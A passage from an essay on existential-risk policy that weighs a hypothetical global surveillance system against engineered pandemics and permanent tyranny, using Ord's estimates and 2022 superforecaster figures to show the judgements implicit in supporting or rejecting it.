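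Anyone who supports or opposes the system is making a judgement about the same five quantities, even if they refuse to use numbers. The model at least makes that judgement explicit. Someone who accepts Ord's figure for engineered pandemics, thinks surveillance would prevent half of them and considers tyranny as bad as extinction has to believe that the yearly risk of permanent capture is below 1 in 6,000 to support the system, or above it to reject the system. Nobody has evidence that could establish either belief, because no such institution has ever existed.

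The model also omits recoverable losses, and including them might change the answer. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster thought a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity within five years was about nine times as likely as extinction. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today would give those deaths great weight, which strengthens the case for surveillance. The same person would also have to count tyrannies that last only a few decades, which are the only kind that have existed so far.
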